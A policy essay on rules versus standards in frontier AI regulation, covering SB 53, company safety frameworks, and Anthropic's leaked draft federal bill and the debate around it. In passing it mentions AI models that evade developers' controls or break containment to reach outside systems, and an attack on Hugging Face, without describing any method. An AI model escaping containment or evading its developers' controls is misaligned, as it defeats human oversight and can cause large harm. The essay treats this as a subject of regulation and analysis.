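In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow argued that rules and standards differ mainly in when somebody works out their content. Lawmakers who set a speed limit have to study roads and accidents beforehand. If they ban excessive speed instead, drivers have to guess what that means, and a judge decides afterwards. Rules therefore take more work to write than standards but less work each time someone applies them.

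Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule takes 100 hours to write and 1 hour to apply in each case, while a standard takes 20 hours to write and 5 hours to apply. After n cases, the rule has taken 100 + n hours and the standard 20 + 5n. The totals are equal at 20 cases, and beyond that the rule takes less time.

Now suppose the technology changes so fast that the rule has to be rewritten every 10 cases, at full cost each time. The standard can stay as it is, because "adequate" can cover new circumstances. The rule now costs 110 for every 10 cases, or 11 per case, and its total cost stays above the standard's. To compete in the long run, each version of the rule would have to last about 25 cases, which would bring its cost per case down to 5.

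Whoever rewrites a rule can usually keep most of its text, though, so the last column of the table assumes that each rewrite costs only 30.

| Cases so far | Standard | Rule that lasts | Rule rewritten every 10 cases at 100 | Rule rewritten every 10 cases at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 20 | 120 | 120 | 220 | 150 |
| 50 | 270 | 150 | 550 | 270 |
| 100 | 520 | 200 | 1,100 | 470 |

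If the rule is easy to revise, it catches up after 50 cases, so rapid change is a good argument for a standard only when revising the rule is difficult.

The number of cases a rule covers also depends on how many companies share it. Suppose a developer makes ten release decisions a year and a rule goes out of date after six months. The developer will have used its own rule five times, too few to justify the work of writing it. Twelve such developers sharing one rule would have used it 60 times, which is enough. Kaplow's argument therefore supports detailed rules from a regulator or an industry body more than those from each company.

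Standards can also become more like rules over time. Once a court has decided that 70 miles per hour was excessive on a certain road, other drivers can learn this because courts publish their decisions. When a company's managers decide that a filter is adequate, their colleagues may treat the decision as a precedent, but outsiders learn nothing from it.

Kaplow's argument that a precise rule can be too expensive to write also doesn't apply to a company that has already written one. The hypothetical company has paid somebody to work out the 95% figure and put it in a note. It may have other reasons for publishing only the word "adequate".

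### What makes a rule precise?

*The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), by the law professor Colin Diver, separates three qualities of a precise rule. Their names are easy to misread in a discussion of secrecy.

- **Transparency** means that the words have a clear and generally accepted meaning. It is close to determinacy and has nothing to do with disclosure.
- **Accessibility** means that people can apply the rule to a real situation without too much effort. It doesn't mean public availability, so a rule in a locked safe could be perfectly accessible in Diver's sense.
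- **Congruence** means that the rule produces the behaviour its authors wanted. This is not Fuller's sense of the word.

Diver's example is a rule about when airline pilots must stop flying. "Nobody may fly after their sixtieth birthday" is clear and easy to apply, but it grounds some healthy pilots and lets some sick ones fly. "Nobody may fly who poses an unreasonable risk of an accident" covers the right pilots, but nobody knows exactly who they are. A long set of tables combining blood pressure, experience and other factors could be clear and cover the right pilots, but it would be very tedious to use.

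The invented company's 95% mark has the same weakness as the age limit. A filter could meet it by stopping 96 of 100 clumsy attempts and still fail against one skilled attacker. The company could instead set separate marks for novices, experts and people with automated tools, for each kind of pathogen. These marks would match the danger more closely, but few outsiders could check them, and the company would have to revise them whenever attackers found a new method. A reader who asks for more precision should therefore say which of the three qualities she wants.

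### Principles first, rules later

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung et al., 2024) applies this debate to frontier AI. It describes a spectrum from principles, such as "AI systems should be safe and secure", to specific rules, such as a requirement to test for dangerous capabilities by a set protocol. Specific rules are easier to enforce, but they can go out of date or encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better but leave more uncertainty about what they require.

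They recommend that lawmakers start with principles, have regulators closely oversee how developers follow them, and urgently build up the regulators' expertise. The requirements should probably become more specific over time. This advice assumes that people understand the risks poorly, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve them.

California's SB 53 lets developers describe their own "approach" to each topic, but it doesn't give the state the detailed internal information that close oversight would require. Without that oversight, the case for principles over detailed rules is much weaker, because the regulator won't learn which specific rules to write later.

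Detailed rules that are left for later may never get written. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) gives the example of a 2022 US law on reporting cyber incidents. Four years after Congress passed it, officials still hadn't settled on a definition of the incidents companies must report. Congress had postponed that decision, and in the meantime companies had neither a rule nor a judge's interpretation to follow.

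Some requirements can be written in detail before the science improves. A legislature can already require a company to report an incident within 15 days, or to name the post responsible for approving a release. It is much harder to specify today what percentage of attacks a filter must stop in 2028. Schuett et al. also think the right level of detail varies between requirements.

SB 53 resembles what Cary Coglianese and David Lazer call management-based regulation, in their 2003 article of that name. Under this approach, a regulator makes a company plan how to control its own risks, rather than telling it what equipment to use or what results to achieve. Food safety law, for example, often requires a processor to work out where contamination could happen, set limits at those points, and keep records.

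Coglianese and Lazer argue that such regulation suits industries where companies differ a lot and the regulator can't easily measure results. Frontier AI clearly meets the second condition, since a year without a catastrophe doesn't show that a company was careful. Whether it meets the first is less clear. The handful of frontier developers train fairly similar models, so one testing rule might suit all of them better than one rule could suit thousands of food factories. But their methods may change so quickly that next year's models differ more from this year's than one company's models differ from another's.

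Some evidence suggests that compulsory planning can work. Several US states require factories to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals, often without making them carry out the plan. *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (Lori Bennear, 2007) found that factories in those states cut their toxic releases more than factories elsewhere, although the advantage seemed to fade after about six years. Researchers could measure those releases, but nobody has a comparable measure of the catastrophic risk from an AI model.

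### Karnofsky's case for starting early

In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky argued for writing specific commitments before the science is mature. He means the if-then promises found in most safety frameworks, which include a delay if the protections aren't ready. He thinks developers should adopt rough versions quickly and improve them with experience, because dangerous capabilities may arrive before researchers agree on ideal thresholds. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and later joined the company, so he has a personal connection to the best-known example of such commitments.

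His approach matches the last column of the table, where rules are easy to revise and therefore worth writing early. An imperfect threshold also gives critics something specific to improve. An expert can say that 95% is too low or that the test is too easy, but would find it difficult to suggest a correction to "adequate".

A commitment that is easy for a company to improve is also easy to abandon, and Anthropic has improved some commitments and abandoned others in revising its policy. Replacing an outdated test is very different from dropping a promise to stop, so a company could change technical methods whenever it needs to but announce any weaker promise a month before relying on it. SB 53 instead lets a company publish a material change up to 30 days after making it.

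### Do publication and liability make promises vaguer?

Many lawyers would expect companies to keep their published safety rules vague, since SB 53's fines make an exact number riskier to publish than the word "adequate". But a regulator may reject a vague document, and the incentive alone doesn't show what companies do.

Research on investors' lawsuits gives the claim some support. *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior* (Rogers and Van Buskirk, 2009) examined about 800 lawsuits over companies' disclosures and found that companies tended to give investors less information after being sued. American courts also often dismiss claims based on vaguely optimistic statements, such as "our controls are strong", because they think no reasonable investor relies on them. However, the study measured how much companies disclosed, not how vaguely they wrote, and most of those disclosures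 were about business prospects.

Website privacy policies, by contrast, became more specific on average after the EU's data protection law took effect, even though the law threatens large fines. Linden and colleagues compared 6,278 policies from before and after the change in *The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR* (2020). Some policies covered more topics but in vaguer language. A likely reason for the overall trend is that the law specifies what companies must explain, while SB 53 only requires them to describe how they "approach" a topic.

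The evidence from frontier AI is thin and mixed. Anthropic removed several exact figures from its policy in October 2024, before any law required it to follow that policy, so the prospect of fines under SB 53 can't easily explain the change. Criticism of a published promise might have played some part. Since SB 53 took effect, Anthropic and OpenAI have published some new figures, such as OpenAI's 35-second limit for stopping research models.

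OpenAI put that limit in a blog post, and Anthropic's new figures are in a policy separate from its SB 53 framework. Lawyers may be keeping numbers out of the documents that could lead to fines, or engineers may write one kind of document and compliance staff the other.

Liability could also lead companies to narrow their promises without making them vaguer. After a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking its framework with GPT-5.3-Codex, the company promised to word the disputed clause more explicitly. If it does, the rule will be clearer but may require less of OpenAI, and a researcher who only counted vague words would record the change as an improvement.

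A better test would compare the same companies' frameworks before and after January 2026. Researchers could count deadlines, percentages and words such as "may", and separately record how much each promise requires. They would also need to do this for developers below SB 53's revenue threshold, as a comparison group. If only the companies that risk fines became vaguer, liability would be a plausible cause. But so few developers have published frameworks that one unusual company could change the result.

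The claim that liability makes safety frameworks vaguer is reasonable but unproven. Internal documents would be more convincing evidence. An email showing that a lawyer deleted "95%" to avoid a fine would be direct evidence, at least for that company. So would a framework that is vague in public but precise in the confidential copy given to the EU's AI Office, although the difference might come from concerns about publicity or misuse rather than fines. An evaluator embedded in the company could look for such differences if allowed to see the drafts.

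### The bill that Anthropic circulated

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Anthropic confirmed the same day that it was circulating the draft, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The draft put the company's June proposal, the Advanced AI Framework, into legislative language. In that proposal, Anthropic (2026) wanted developers to test for catastrophic risks, publish their findings and answer to an agency that could act on the results.

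CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* summarises the bill's harm threshold, as reported by Politico. The government could block a model's release or use only if the model poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) points out that AI-powered fraud would not count.

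The two numbers are less precise than they look, because a judge would have to apply them to deaths that haven't happened. Suppose one model would almost certainly help to kill 40 people, and another has a 2% chance of helping to kill 5,000. The second is worse on average, with 100 expected deaths. The government clearly couldn't block the first model. It could block the second only if a judge thought a 2% chance was enough to make the risk "foreseeable" and "imminent". Those words are standards, and the judge would have very little time to decide what they mean.

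The draft gives very little of the job of writing detailed rules to the government.

| Question | Who would decide under the draft |
|---|---|
| What goes into a safety plan? | The developer, which would have to publish it |
| Who is qualified to evaluate a developer? | The evaluators, who would register with the Commerce Department but certify themselves |
| What counts as a safe model? | Not the Commerce Department, which could never set requirements for this |
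| When must a model stop? | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request |

The developer could pay its evaluator as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

### Criticism and defence

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares Anthropic's draft bill unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from July. Hashim's main complaints are that anyone could become an evaluator and that a dangerous model would be very hard to block. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. This seems likely if developers can choose their evaluators and nobody sets a minimum standard for audits.

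The draft would also override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, including much of SB 53. The Commerce Department couldn't tighten the requirements either, so only Congress could. In Kaplow's framework, Anthropic proposed the hardest way to revise a rule about a technology that it expects to change extremely fast.

Anthropic had previously argued for the opposite. When it endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it wrote that regulators should be able to update rules as AI advances. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's June framework proposed a review, at least once a year, of which developers the law covers. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, complained that the draft was weaker than that framework and, in places, than existing state laws. Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is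 Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes his criticism and several others.

Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the draft bill would require a court to consider how an order blocking a model would harm its developer and users, but didn't mention the harm from leaving the model in use. He thought the bill would probably make it harder than it is now for a court to restrict a dangerous model.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft bill in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said the harm threshold came directly from California law, but agreed it was probably time to reconsider it. That law, SB 53, uses the threshold to decide which risks developers must plan for and describe, whereas Anthropic's draft uses it to decide when the government may stop a model. This difference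 weakens Cimino's defence, because a threshold suitable for requiring a report may be far too high for preventing a disaster.

Cimino had a better answer on court review. He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and that courts should guard against its abuse, but that the bar for using it can't be so high that the government never does. Anthropic had reason to worry about abuse, since the government had forced it to suspend two models in June. Bullock, who called the draft "pretty reasonable" overall, also thought that someone who cares about safety might limit the executive's powers if they didn't trust it to use them responsibly.

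Distrust of officials is usually a reason to write more detailed rules, because a published rule also limits the people who enforce it. If Congress set out which test results justify an order, the Commerce Department would find it harder to single out a company that the president dislikes. Congress could still require a judge's approval for each order. It would also need a way to update the tests, perhaps by letting an expert body revise them after public comment.

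Cimino also pointed to two changes that Anthropic had made after the summer's incidents. The first would let a court halt a developer's internal use of a dangerous model, which even Mowshowitz called a big improvement. The second would require developers to report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems. Mowshowitz objected that an attack like the one on Hugging Face wouldn't reach the harm threshold. That is a good objection to the rule on blocking models, but the reporting rule would apparently cover such an attack.

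### What Anthropic proposed next

Within days, Anthropic said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Cimino said the company wanted to make clearer that states could still set requirements for evaluators, and was looking for ways to stop developers from shopping around for a lenient evaluator. On 5 November, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, still described the bill as an early, private draft.

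In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) offered what he called an early outline of legislation, with five principles. The outline addresses two of the main complaints. According to a Greek news report, InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out mandatory tests, and states could pass stricter laws than the federal minimum. Companies that met the new requirements could still be liable for harm under ordinary civil law. The states' power to pass stricter laws could matter soon, because Lau and colleagues think states may move faster than the new Congress.

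Amodei's outline mixes rules and standards. It proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve future ones. Anthropic itself plans to try a shorter period of 14 days. Once the law had defined which models and uses it covers, an evaluator could check compliance with either period by comparing dates in the company's records.

Another of his principles would let someone block training or deployment if a model's capabilities pass certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. "Matching" is as open to interpretation as "adequate", so the law would have to say who decides what it means. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would go much further and ban AI that is "too powerful for humans to control". The ban would still depend on a test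 for when humans can no longer control a model, and on who writes that test.
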